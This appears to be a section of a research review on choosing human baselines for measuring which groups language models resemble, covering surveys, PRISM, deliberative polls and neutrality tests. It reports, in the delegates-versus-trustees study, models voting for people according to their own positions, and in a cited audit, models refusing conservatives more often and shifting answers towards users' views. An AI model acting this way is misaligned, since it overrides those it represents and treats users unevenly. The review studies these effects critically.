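This is evidence about the quality of GPT-4's advice, not about whether GPT-4 resembles Appiah. Two advisers could give opposite answers to a reader who asks whether to confess to an affair, and both could earn 5 out of 7 for explaining themselves well. Knowing who wrote the advice can also affect how people judge it. In a second experiment with 642 people, participants chose GPT-4's reply 54% of the time when they did not know who had written it and 47% of the time when they did, although the replies were the same.

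People can even prefer a model's answers while noticing that they differ from human ones. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), 299 American adults compared moral judgements written by people with ones written by GPT-4. According to Meincke and colleagues' summary, participants thought GPT-4's reasoning was better than that of the human writers, who were undergraduates, and could also tell the two apart.

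To measure resemblance, Meincke and colleagues would have needed to record what each reply told the reader to do and count how often Appiah and GPT-4 agreed. The two may sometimes have differed, since on a few of the lighter dilemmas, such as whether to move unattended beach gear, Appiah gave clear instructions while GPT-4 stayed abstract. Even perfect agreement would show only that GPT-4 resembles one philosopher, and other ethicists might have answered the same letters differently.

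## Can a different baseline reverse which group a model is closer to?

Survey respondents, people who post online, deliberators and experts often answer the same question differently, so changing the baseline nearly always changes a model's closeness scores. It less often reverses which of two groups the model is closer to, because that depends on how both groups' answers shift.

### The midpoint condition

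Take a yes-or-no question on which liberals say yes more often than conservatives. With only two options, the Wasserstein distance between a model and a group is the difference between their shares of yes answers. The boundary is therefore halfway between the groups:

midpoint = (liberals' share + conservatives' share) / 2

A model above the midpoint is closer to liberals, and a model below it is closer to conservatives. Suppose a model says yes 60% of the time, and a researcher compares it first with survey respondents and then with people who post about the subject:

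| Baseline | Liberals | Conservatives | Midpoint | Distance from liberals | Distance from conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 70% | 45% | 57.5% | 10 points | 15 points |
| Posters | 90% | 35% | 62.5% | 30 points | 25 points |

The model's answers stay the same, but it goes from being closer to liberals to being closer to conservatives because 60% lies between the two midpoints. A model at 55% would be closer to conservatives on both baselines, and one at 65% would be closer to liberals on both.

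The midpoint moves by the average of the two groups' changes. Here liberals rise by 20 points and conservatives fall by 10, so the midpoint rises by 5. If conservatives had also fallen by 20, the midpoint would have stayed at 57.5% and no model could have become closer to the other group, even though the gap between the groups would have grown from 25 points to 65. On a yes-or-no question, a different baseline can reverse which group a model is closer to only if one group moves more than the other or both move in the same direction.

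Deliberation can produce such lopsided changes. Republican support for many climate measures rose from around 35% to 55% in the 2021 *America in One Room*. If Democrats had stayed at 85% on one of these measures, the midpoint between the parties would have risen from 60% to 70%. A model at 65% would then have switched from being closer to Democrats to being closer to Republicans.

Other shifts are much smaller. Wali and Tayyab report that in the 2019 event, hostility towards political opponents fell by 0.07 points among Democrats and 0.37 among Republicans, on a scale from 0 to 10. The midpoint between the two averages fell by only 0.22 points, so a reversal could occur only if the model's score lay in the narrow band between the old and new midpoints.

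All this assumes that the same group says yes more often in both baselines. If a different group does so in each baseline, the models that change sides are instead those above both midpoints or below both. This is the only way to reverse the result for a model that always says yes, because no midpoint can rise above 100%. Some chatbots do give the same answer every time, as Claude Opus 4.6 did on most questions in the European study.

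Most studies average over many questions, which makes reversals rarer still. In the example, the model goes from being 5 points closer to liberals than to conservatives to being 5 points closer to conservatives. If the results for nine other questions stay the same, the average gap changes by only 1 point. That can still be enough to reverse a small gap. In OpinionQA, text-davinci-003 was 3.8 points closer to liberals than to conservatives, but the base model davinci was only 0.1 points closer to liberals. A new baseline could easily reverse davinci's result, but the original gap was too small to mean much.

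### What would prove a real case

To show that the human data caused a reversal, a researcher has to keep everything else the same: the model version, the questions, the prompts and the score. Changing the score can reverse the result by itself, even on a yes-or-no question. Compared with the posters above, a model at 64% is closer to liberals by the Wasserstein distance (26 points, versus 29 from conservatives) but closer to conservatives by the Jensen-Shannon distance (0.25, versus 0.27 from liberals).

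The groups should also be defined the same way in both baselines. If liberals are people who call themselves liberal in the survey, but on Twitter they are people who share left-leaning news, a reversal could come entirely from the change in definition rather than from how people behave online.

The researcher then has to rule out chance. *Same Output, Different Gold* (2026) has a suitable method, though it uses it to rank two human annotators who marked passages of text in several languages. It scores both annotators against one answer key and then against another. The difference between their scores is the margin, and the change in the margin from one key to the other is the "swing". Recalculating the swing on many random resamples shows how large a swing chance could produce.

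In a study of whom a model reflects, the margin would be the model's closeness to liberals minus its closeness to conservatives. If the margin clearly differs between two baselines, the choice of baseline matters, but it does not necessarily reverse the result. For example, if the margin falls from 5 points to 1, the model is still closer to liberals. A convincing reversal needs a margin clearly above zero on one baseline and clearly below zero on the other.

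### How published comparisons measure up

No published study appears to pass this test. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) come closest in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, which compares 43 models with three groups of Americans. They asked the models to vote on 1,221 bills that came before Congress since 2007, decide 1,749 Supreme Court cases, and answer 46 policy questions from a survey of 60,000 voters.

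Most models looked moderate compared with the justices, agreeing with Democratic and Republican appointees at similar rates, but every model was on the Democratic side compared with voters. Some were more liberal than the average person who identified as a strong Democrat. GLM 5 Turbo was among the most conservative models on the bills but among the most liberal on the survey questions, and Phi 3.5 MoE was the reverse.

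The questions changed along with the baseline, so this result may not be due to the baseline alone. Many Supreme Court cases are decided unanimously or nearly so, and a model that picks the winning side in those cases will agree with both camps. Voters answered questions about abortion and gun control, on which the parties are far apart. The researchers also used a different statistical method for each group to place people and models on a political scale, and told the models to act as a legislator, a judge or a voter. The role-play probably matters least, because removing it from the voter prompt changed the answers about as little as rewording the prompt did. A cleaner test would ask voters about the same bills Congress voted on and place everyone on one scale.

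Other comparisons fall short for different reasons:

| Human data | Apparent result | Why it isn't a test of reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Pew's panel (Santurkar and colleagues) and Twitter (He and colleagues) | Lean depends on the model in the survey; on Twitter, liberal on COVID-19 but unclear on abortion | Different models, topics, tasks, scores and definitions of a liberal |
| Justices and voters (Aldahoul and colleagues) | Moderate next to justices, liberal next to voters | Different questions, roles and scales |
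| People before and after deliberation (Hewitt and colleagues; Wali and Tayyab) | Models and chatbot users often shift differently from deliberators | Compares changes of opinion, not the closeness of default answers |
| Lay people and lawyers (Arbel) | Five of eight models closer to lay people | Same questions, but one comparison of two groups, with no second baseline |
| Reddit and Weibo (Mao and colleagues) | Western models do better on Reddit, Chinese models on Weibo | Different polls, and the models predict votes instead of giving their own answers |

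Direct tests may be missing partly because many studies don't specify whose answers count. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) reviewed 70 works on representing diverse human preferences. Only 29 specified both how the model should handle people's disagreement and which real people's answers should define success.

Their review gives an invented example in which two groups are the same size, and 80% of the first and 20% of the second prefer option A. When a model is steered to answer for each group, it chooses A 20% of the time for the first and 80% for the second. The population and the model both choose A half the time overall, so they match perfectly, even though the model reverses the two groups' preferences. Comparing the model with each group separately would instead show an error of 60 percentage points for each.

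A direct test could use survey answers Pew already has from Twitter users who also shared their account names. A researcher could score a model against these answers twice, first weighting people to match the population and then weighting them by how often they tweet. The respondents, questions, model and scoring method would stay the same, so any reversal would come from giving heavy posters more influence. This would not test whether people express different views in their posts than in surveys.

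### When different people choose the best model

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, by Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, is the best-known study of how the choice of participants affects which model people prefer. The researchers recruited 1,500 English speakers, born in 75 countries, through Prolific in late 2023. The British and American samples roughly matched the census on age, gender and ethnicity, and separate studies in 33 other countries had quotas to keep any one region from dominating. The full sample was still disproportionately white, Western and educated.

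Of these participants, 1,396 then talked to the models, usually in six conversations. Two could be about anything, two were about the participant's values, and two were about something controversial in their community. Up to four of 21 models answered each opening message. Participants rated the answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a score from 1 to 100.

The ranking of the models depended on who rated them. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans than it did overall, the smallest Llama 2 model ranked seven places lower in Asia, and Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher in Africa. Some of these differences could be due to chance, since only 60 participants were from Asia, and the top ten models were almost tied even in random samples of 100 people from the whole study.

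Kirk and colleagues also tested what would happen if one group chose a model for everyone. They repeatedly drew a sample of Americans, found the model that the sample rated highest on average, and checked how the wider population and particular groups had rated it. They used representative samples of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people, as well as samples of 100 people who were all men, all white, or all 45 or older.

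Smaller samples were more likely to pick a model that the population liked less. Samples of 100 men also tended to pick models that the population liked less than the ones picked by representative samples of 100. For any given rating level, the representative samples were at least as likely to pick a model that the population rated at or above that level.

Choosing models with samples of 100 white people seemed to work slightly better for the population as a whole than using representative samples, but the models chosen that way were worse for people who weren't white. An average over everyone would have hidden that loss. The results for Britain were similar.

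The differences were fairly small. Kirk and colleagues plot them without giving exact sizes, but the average ratings lie roughly between 60 and 75 out of 100, whichever group chose the model. No choice could have satisfied everyone, since even the most popular model in the American sample was the favourite only 45% of the time when it appeared alongside up to three others.

The experiment can't show whether the groups wanted different things from a model or talked to it about different things. If men asked more questions that one model answered well, they would choose that model even if they had the same tastes as women. The samples were also too small to represent Americans on traits that the researchers didn't measure.

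Some of the disagreement comes from taste. In 40 cases, at least two participants rated the same reply to the same message, and their highest and lowest scores differed by an average of 35 points. When one person rated identical replies more than once, the average difference was 6 points.

### Preference is not resemblance

None of this shows whose views the models share. People can rate an answer highly without agreeing with it, as with GPT-4's ethical advice. When Kirk and colleagues asked what mattered in a model, participants rated helpfulness 89 out of 100 on average, but reflecting their own values or culture only 54.

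Style also affected the ratings. Replies with numbered or bulleted lists scored about 7 points higher than similar replies without them, while refusals scored about 9 points lower. Together, the measured features of style and wording explained only 6% of the variation in scores, but a group that likes lists will still favour a model that writes them, regardless of politics.

PRISM also seems to reverse the ranking of two models on Chatbot Arena, a website where volunteers compare models' answers. GPT-4 Turbo won 59% of its comparisons on Arena but 42% in PRISM, while Zephyr 7B, a small open model, won 30% on Arena and 50% in PRISM. Here too, the conversations differed as well as the raters. Arena users often asked for help with coding and other tasks, while PRISM encouraged participants to discuss values and controversies and told the models to keep their replies to 50 words or fewer. A small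 model may do much better under those conditions, whoever the raters are.

### Groups that models favour on several baselines

For several broad traits, models are closer to the same groups under different baselines, which suggests that reversals are uncommon. In both OpinionQA and the European study, commercial models were closer to educated and well-off people. Two studies of moral judgements with very different participants found much the same.

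*How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues, 2025) compared eleven models with 100 American workers from Mechanical Turk, 83 of whom were white. The models and workers judged 400 rules of thumb, such as "It is good to be patient", with fifty workers judging each rule. For each group of workers, the researchers took the most common answer to each rule and measured how many steps away the model's answer was.

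Nine models were closest to people aged 18 to 29, and the other two to people in their thirties. Nine were closest to people with a bachelor's degree. Eight were closest to people earning between $75,000 and $100,000, and the other three, GPT-4o and two Gemini models, were closest to people earning under $30,000.

These results are weak evidence on their own. The workers estimated how many other people would agree with each rule, not whether they agreed themselves. Only 15 of them were in the $75,000 to $100,000 group, so seven or eight answers typically decided that group's view of a rule. Agreement among all 100 workers was slightly below chance, so the group's most common answer could easily have been different with other workers.

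Santy, Liang and colleagues (2023) recruited 1,096 volunteers from 87 countries for *NLPositionality*. The volunteers rated how acceptable 300 actions were and judged whether 300 statements were hate speech. They weren't paid, but they learned how their judgements compared with those of AI systems and other people. The actions came from the same dataset as Galarnyk's rules of thumb, but the two studies had different participants.

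The researchers correlated each group's average ratings with GPT-4's answers. On acceptability, the correlation was 0.74 for people who grew up in English-speaking countries, 0.70 for people in their twenties and 0.69 for people with a college education. It was 0.60 for people in their sixties and 0.47 for people who grew up in Latin America.

Part of this gap may come from the number of ratings each group supplied. People from English-speaking countries supplied about 28 ratings per action, while people from Latin America supplied about one. An average of 28 ratings is much less noisy than a single rating, so it would correlate more strongly with GPT-4 even if both groups held the same views. But the number of ratings doesn't explain everything, because people from countries the researchers class as Confucian supplied fewer than two per action, and their correlation was also 0.74.

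In the study, which group GPT-4 was closer to differed between the two tasks. It was closer to white participants on acceptability (0.70, against 0.63 for Asian participants) but marginally closer to Asian participants on hate speech (0.39, against 0.38 for white participants). Both sets of ratings came from the same pool of volunteers, so this is not a reversal caused by changing the baseline.

Young, educated people use the internet more and are easier to recruit for online studies, so Galarnyk and Santy could share these selection effects. The larger surveys are a better check because they also reached people who rarely go online. Education stands out in those surveys too, which suggests that it isn't only an effect of online recruitment.

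The political lean of recent chatbots is also fairly consistent. Aldahoul and colleagues found that every model they compared with voters leaned Democratic, and He and colleagues found that every model was closer to liberals in its tweets about COVID-19. Because this lean holds when the people, questions, models and scores all change at once, it would probably hold if only the people changed, although two of the changes could have cancelled each other out.

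The results agree less on finer distinctions and small gaps. Galarnyk and colleagues found six models closest to women and five closest to men, and in the European study the gap between women and men was tiny. The European study also found people with doctorates closest to the models, but in Santy and colleagues' data GPT-4 correlated less with people with PhDs (0.61) than with people whose education stopped at college (0.69). This reversal could be real, or it could come from the different questions or from sparse data, since people with PhDs supplied only two or three ratings per action, compared with about fifteen for the college group.

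## Which baseline suits which claim?

A researcher should first decide what she wants to claim about a model, then choose the baseline that fits. Surveys, collections of posts, deliberating panels and groups of economists can all provide good human data, but they support different claims.

### Four claims and their baselines

To claim that a chatbot's opinions resemble those of a country's adults, a researcher needs a weighted, representative survey, because the claim covers quiet people as much as talkative ones. Heavy posters would dominate a sample of posts from X, and a deliberative poll would describe people who had spent a weekend studying the subject. The researcher also has to name the country. In *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, GPT-5 had the highest average closeness of any model, at 0.86, but a high world average is poor evidence about any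 one country.

When the claim is that a program simulates an online forum realistically, the baseline should include heavy posters in proportion to how much they post, because they write most of what appears there. In the earlier example, 60% of all posts were angry, but only 25% of the typical user's were. A simulator that produced 25% angry posts would match the typical user but make the forum seem less than half as angry as it is. A survey baseline would not reveal this error, because it does not record tone.

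For claims about how a chatbot changes its users' opinions, the baseline can be a deliberative poll, as in *DeliberationBench*. Suppose support for a tax rises from 40% to 50% among people who discuss it with a chatbot. If the baseline is an ordinary survey, the chatbot has moved them 10 points away from public opinion. But if support rises to 55% in a deliberative poll, the same change looks more like learning.

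For advice on technical questions, the baseline should be specialists in the field, or the facts where someone can check them. Using public opinion as the baseline would reward models for repeating common errors. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, cite evidence that typical respondents in rich countries underestimate the share of the world's children who are vaccinated. A model that matched these respondents perfectly would misinform its users. Specialists are a suitable baseline for the factual parts of a question, but not for the parts that depend on values.

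### Should a model match anyone?

These claims describe a model, and don't settle whether its developers should try to raise a closeness score. Santurkar and colleagues offer their scores as a way to notice when a model misrepresents a group, and "not necessarily as benchmarks that should be blindly optimized", since a perfect match would include people's prejudices.

The case for representing the public rests on how much chatbots may shape public debate. *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) argues that models that misrepresent or leave out some views risk distorting that debate and marginalising the people who hold them. Someone also has to choose a chatbot's default behaviour, and in Anthropic's (2026) survey of 51,993 Americans, only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. But 43% trusted independent experts,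 so people who distrust companies don't necessarily want chatbots that reflect the public.

It is also unclear what matching the public would mean in a single conversation. If 60% of people support a policy, a model could support it in 60% of its conversations and get a perfect score, but each user would still hear only one opinion, in effect chosen at random.

Kazeev and Phan reject aggregated preferences as a target altogether. They argue that people's values have produced failed states as well as thriving ones, and that people who rate a model's answers tend to reward agreement over correction. They want developers to train models for competence, within firm limits of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Models could still adapt to local customs and reasonable differences in values, but only within those limits. Where bribery is normal, a model that matched local attitudes would help users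 pay bribes, and Kazeev and Phan think models should refuse.

Someone would still have to decide what those limits require, and people disagree about that too. Kazeev and Phan treat unjust laws as a separate problem. They also defend the limits partly by appealing to what people would want from an AI if they thought about it. So they object less to human data in general than to approval given on the spot.

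### Covering the range of views

A model could present all the reasonable opinions instead of matching the public's opinions in proportion. The Overton window is the range of views a society treats as acceptable. Researchers call an answer Overton-pluralistic if it includes every view in that range, however many people hold it.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested whether eight models' answers covered the viewpoints of different groups. They recruited 1,209 Americans through Prolific to match the population on age, gender, ethnicity and party, and chose 60 questions, 45 of them from PRISM. Each participant took three questions and, for each, wrote a short opinion, voted on other participants' opinions, and rated from 1 to 5 how well each model's answer represented their own perspective. The researchers then sorted participants into groups that voted alike, and counted a group's viewpoint as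 covered if its members rated the answer at least 4 on average.

coverage = viewpoints covered / all viewpoints found

The researchers found six viewpoints on gun control. An answer that covered only two of them, the call for stricter laws (61% of participants) and a mixed position (5%), would score 2/6, or 0.33. A second version of the score weights each viewpoint by its share of participants, so the same answer would score 0.66.

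The models' average scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.41, so a typical answer left out more than half of the viewpoints. Counting a viewpoint as covered if any of the eight models had covered it raised the score only to 0.69. OpenAI's o4-mini did best on the 15 political questions but had the lowest weighted score on the questions from PRISM.

The rarer viewpoints rest on very little data. About 60 people answered each question, so a viewpoint held by 5% depends on three people's ratings. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also objects that adding perspectives always improves this score, although it can make an answer harder to read and less acceptable to some groups.

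An Overton score still needs a human baseline, because the range of views comes from whoever took part. If the sample included no devout Muslims, an answer that left out their views could get a perfect score.

### Delegates and trustees

Similar questions arise when a model acts for one person. Political theorists distinguish delegates, who vote as their constituents would, from trustees, who vote for what they think is best. In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had language models play both roles.

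GPT-4o wrote biographies of 100 imaginary Americans, including 39 Democrats and 36 Republicans. Four models then voted on behalf of each person on contested policies, such as raising the minimum wage, and on five policies about matters where experts largely agree: carbon emissions, genetically modified food, free trade, fluoride in water and vaccination.

As a delegate, a model read the biography and predicted how that person would vote. As a trustee, it estimated on a scale from 0 to 100 how well the person would fare after a yes vote and after a no vote, in each of six five-year periods. The researchers added up the estimates for each option:

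U(α) = u₀ + α·u₁ + α²·u₂ + … + α⁵·u₅

Here u₀ is the estimate for the first five years, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. The trustee votes for the option with the higher total. Suppose the estimates are 40, 50, 60, 70, 70 and 70 for "yes", and 60, 55, 50, 50, 50 and 50 for "no". If α is 1, all periods count equally and "yes" wins by 360 to 315. If α is 0.5, "no" wins by about 111 to 95. In a simpler version, the model gave one short-term and one long-term estimate for each option.

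The researchers also asked each model how it would vote with no biography at all. These are the shares of votes on contested policies that agreed with the model's own choice:

| Model | As delegate | As trustee, long-term |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |

When the models judged what was good for a voter in the long run, they moved towards their own positions. Support for more immigration, averaged over the four models, rose from 59% to 92%. Votes on behalf of Republicans and people on low incomes changed most. The models' own choices were mostly liberal, but the shift was not always to the left. For example, Claude Haiku's support for considering race and gender in hiring and admissions fell from 57% to 26%.

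The trustees also agreed more with experts in most cases. Support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%. Across all five expert topics, agreement rose by 17 points for Claude Sonnet and 4 for Claude Haiku, but fell for GPT-4o mini. But Claude Sonnet's support for higher tariffs rose from 63% to 99%, and Claude Haiku's from 57% to 91%, although economists largely favour free trade. Wording may partly explain this, since Fulay and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini's answers on tariffs changed with the phrasing.

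The gain is also hard to interpret because every model's own choice agreed with the experts on all five topics. A trustee that moved towards the experts was therefore also moving towards its own position, so the experiment cannot show whether the gain came from knowledge or bias.

No real voters took part, so nobody knows whether the delegates predicted correctly or the trustees served anyone's interests. Researchers could test a delegate against people's actual votes. A trustee would need a different baseline, such as whether the same people endorsed its vote after studying the policy themselves.

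### What people want an AI to say

People can hold an opinion without wanting a chatbot to repeat it, as the rules that the public wrote for *Collective Constitutional AI* suggest.

*PLURAL* (2026), a dataset for teaching models people's values, partly separates the two. It keeps 41 of 59 groups of questions from international values surveys, those about what people ought to do, such as whether to put family before leisure. It leaves out questions about how the world is, such as whether elections are fair, and about personal habits, such as going to church, because the answers do not settle what an AI should recommend. But someone who puts family first may still not want a chatbot to tell her to, and researchers have to ask her to find out.

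PRISM asked its 1,500 participants to describe, in two to five sentences, how an AI should behave. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) sorted these answers by the values they mentioned. Truthfulness appeared in 49% of the answers, and no other value reached 25%. About 18% did not want an AI to be biased or to influence people's opinions, which is a reason not to reward chatbots for voicing popular views.

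Even the people who wanted truthfulness meant different things by it. Some wanted expert sources, some all sides of a question, and others unpopular facts. Participants disagreed more openly about whether a chatbot should seem human. Of the 15% who mentioned this, 57% were in favour and 33% against.

These percentages show what came to mind first, so they don't mean that the other 51% wanted lies. The sorting was also subjective. A second researcher sorted a tenth of the answers and agreed only moderately with the first (0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

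Developers have also asked the public. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to each of several prompts. The company compared their rankings with those of GPT-5 Thinking, which it had told to apply the Model Spec, OpenAI's written rules for how its models should behave. The rankings agreed about 80% of the time, most often on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and least often on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories.

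The 80% figure depends on how GPT-5 Thinking reads the rules. OpenAI acknowledges that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced the model's reading, which could make the rules look more popular than they are. The figure also needs a human baseline for comparison, such as how often two participants agreed. It covers only the rules, so a chatbot that broke them could still behave in ways the participants disliked.

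### When opponents rate the same answer

Other researchers ask people whether models' answers are slanted. Westwood and two colleagues put 30 political questions to 24 models and had more than 10,000 Americans judge the answers. According to Stanford's business school, participants saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions.

Stray and colleagues define neutrality by approval, because an answer can avoid any slant and still please nobody, as a refusal often does. They first keep only the answers for which no alternative would raise one side's approval without lowering the other's. The most neutral of these is the one with the most equal approval from the two sides.

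To test this definition, they asked 7,434 Americans for their positions on four of 20 disputed issues, such as abortion and gun control, and had them rate one AI answer on each. Some answers were models' defaults. GPT-5.4 also wrote answers that argued for one side, and balanced ones with a short paragraph for each side. These are the average approval scores, from 0 to 1:

| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
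|---|---|---|
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| GPT, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |

So people who disagreed about an issue could approve of the same answer. The balanced answer was the most neutral on 60% of issues, and readers approved of it only slightly less than an answer that favored their side. Grok's default answer was about as even-handed but less popular with both sides. A closeness score wouldn't measure this, because a balanced answer contains no position to compare with anyone's.

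Balanced answers did not satisfy everyone. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26% lower for the balanced answer than for one that took their side. The researchers also chose issues that depend on values. On a factual question, both sides might approve of a wrong answer, which is the danger Kazeev and Phan see in approval.

A model may also treat users differently when it has information about their politics. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026), most models usually declined to take a side on abortion. But the models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Mistral refused to answer conservatives significantly more often than other users, and when models answered, their answers tended to shift towards the user's position. If researchers counted a refusal as a moderate answer, every system except OpenAI's would look balanced. Studies of neutrality should therefore vary the information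 the model has about the user and report refusals separately.

### What to report about a baseline

Published guidance on human baselines mostly concerns tests of ability, in which people set a standard for a model to reach. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge, asks developers to state how many people took part, what qualifications they had and how developers recruited them. It also asks developers to describe the test conditions, including what resources people could use, and any difference between the human and AI tests. Developers with no human baseline should explain why.

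Few reports meet such a standard. *HumanVQA* (2026) checked 101 reports on benchmarks for models that interpret images. Only 49 had a human baseline. Of those, one stated a time limit for the participants, and one gave their screen resolution.

Studies of whom a model reflects should report all of this and more, because their participants represent other people. They should name the reference population and explain how they defined each group, how they weighted the answers and when they collected them. They should also describe what participants had read beforehand and who could see their answers. For posts, they should state whether they averaged over posts or over people, and how they handled text that AI may have written.

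*Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) adds that researchers should specify what they are aligning, to what and for whom, and should not call general preferences "human values" without justifying the stronger term. A study that asked people which answer they liked better should report its results as preferences.

Anthropic's survey is a good model of disclosure. The company gives the dates, the minimum age of 16, the quotas, the weights and the margins of error, which range from 0.6 points nationally to 9.1 in Wyoming. These details also reveal a weakness, which is that the respondents came from an online panel but Anthropic weighted them to represent all residents aged 16 and over, including people who never go online. The margins of error do not include any error from leaving those people out.

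A researcher can report the essentials in a few sentences, as in this invented example: "In May 2026, we asked the model 40 questions about taxes without giving it a persona. Its answers were closer to those of Democrats (0.82) than to those of Republicans (0.77). The human answers came from 5,000 randomly selected American adults, who answered the same questions online in April and named their own party. We weighted their answers by age, sex and education."
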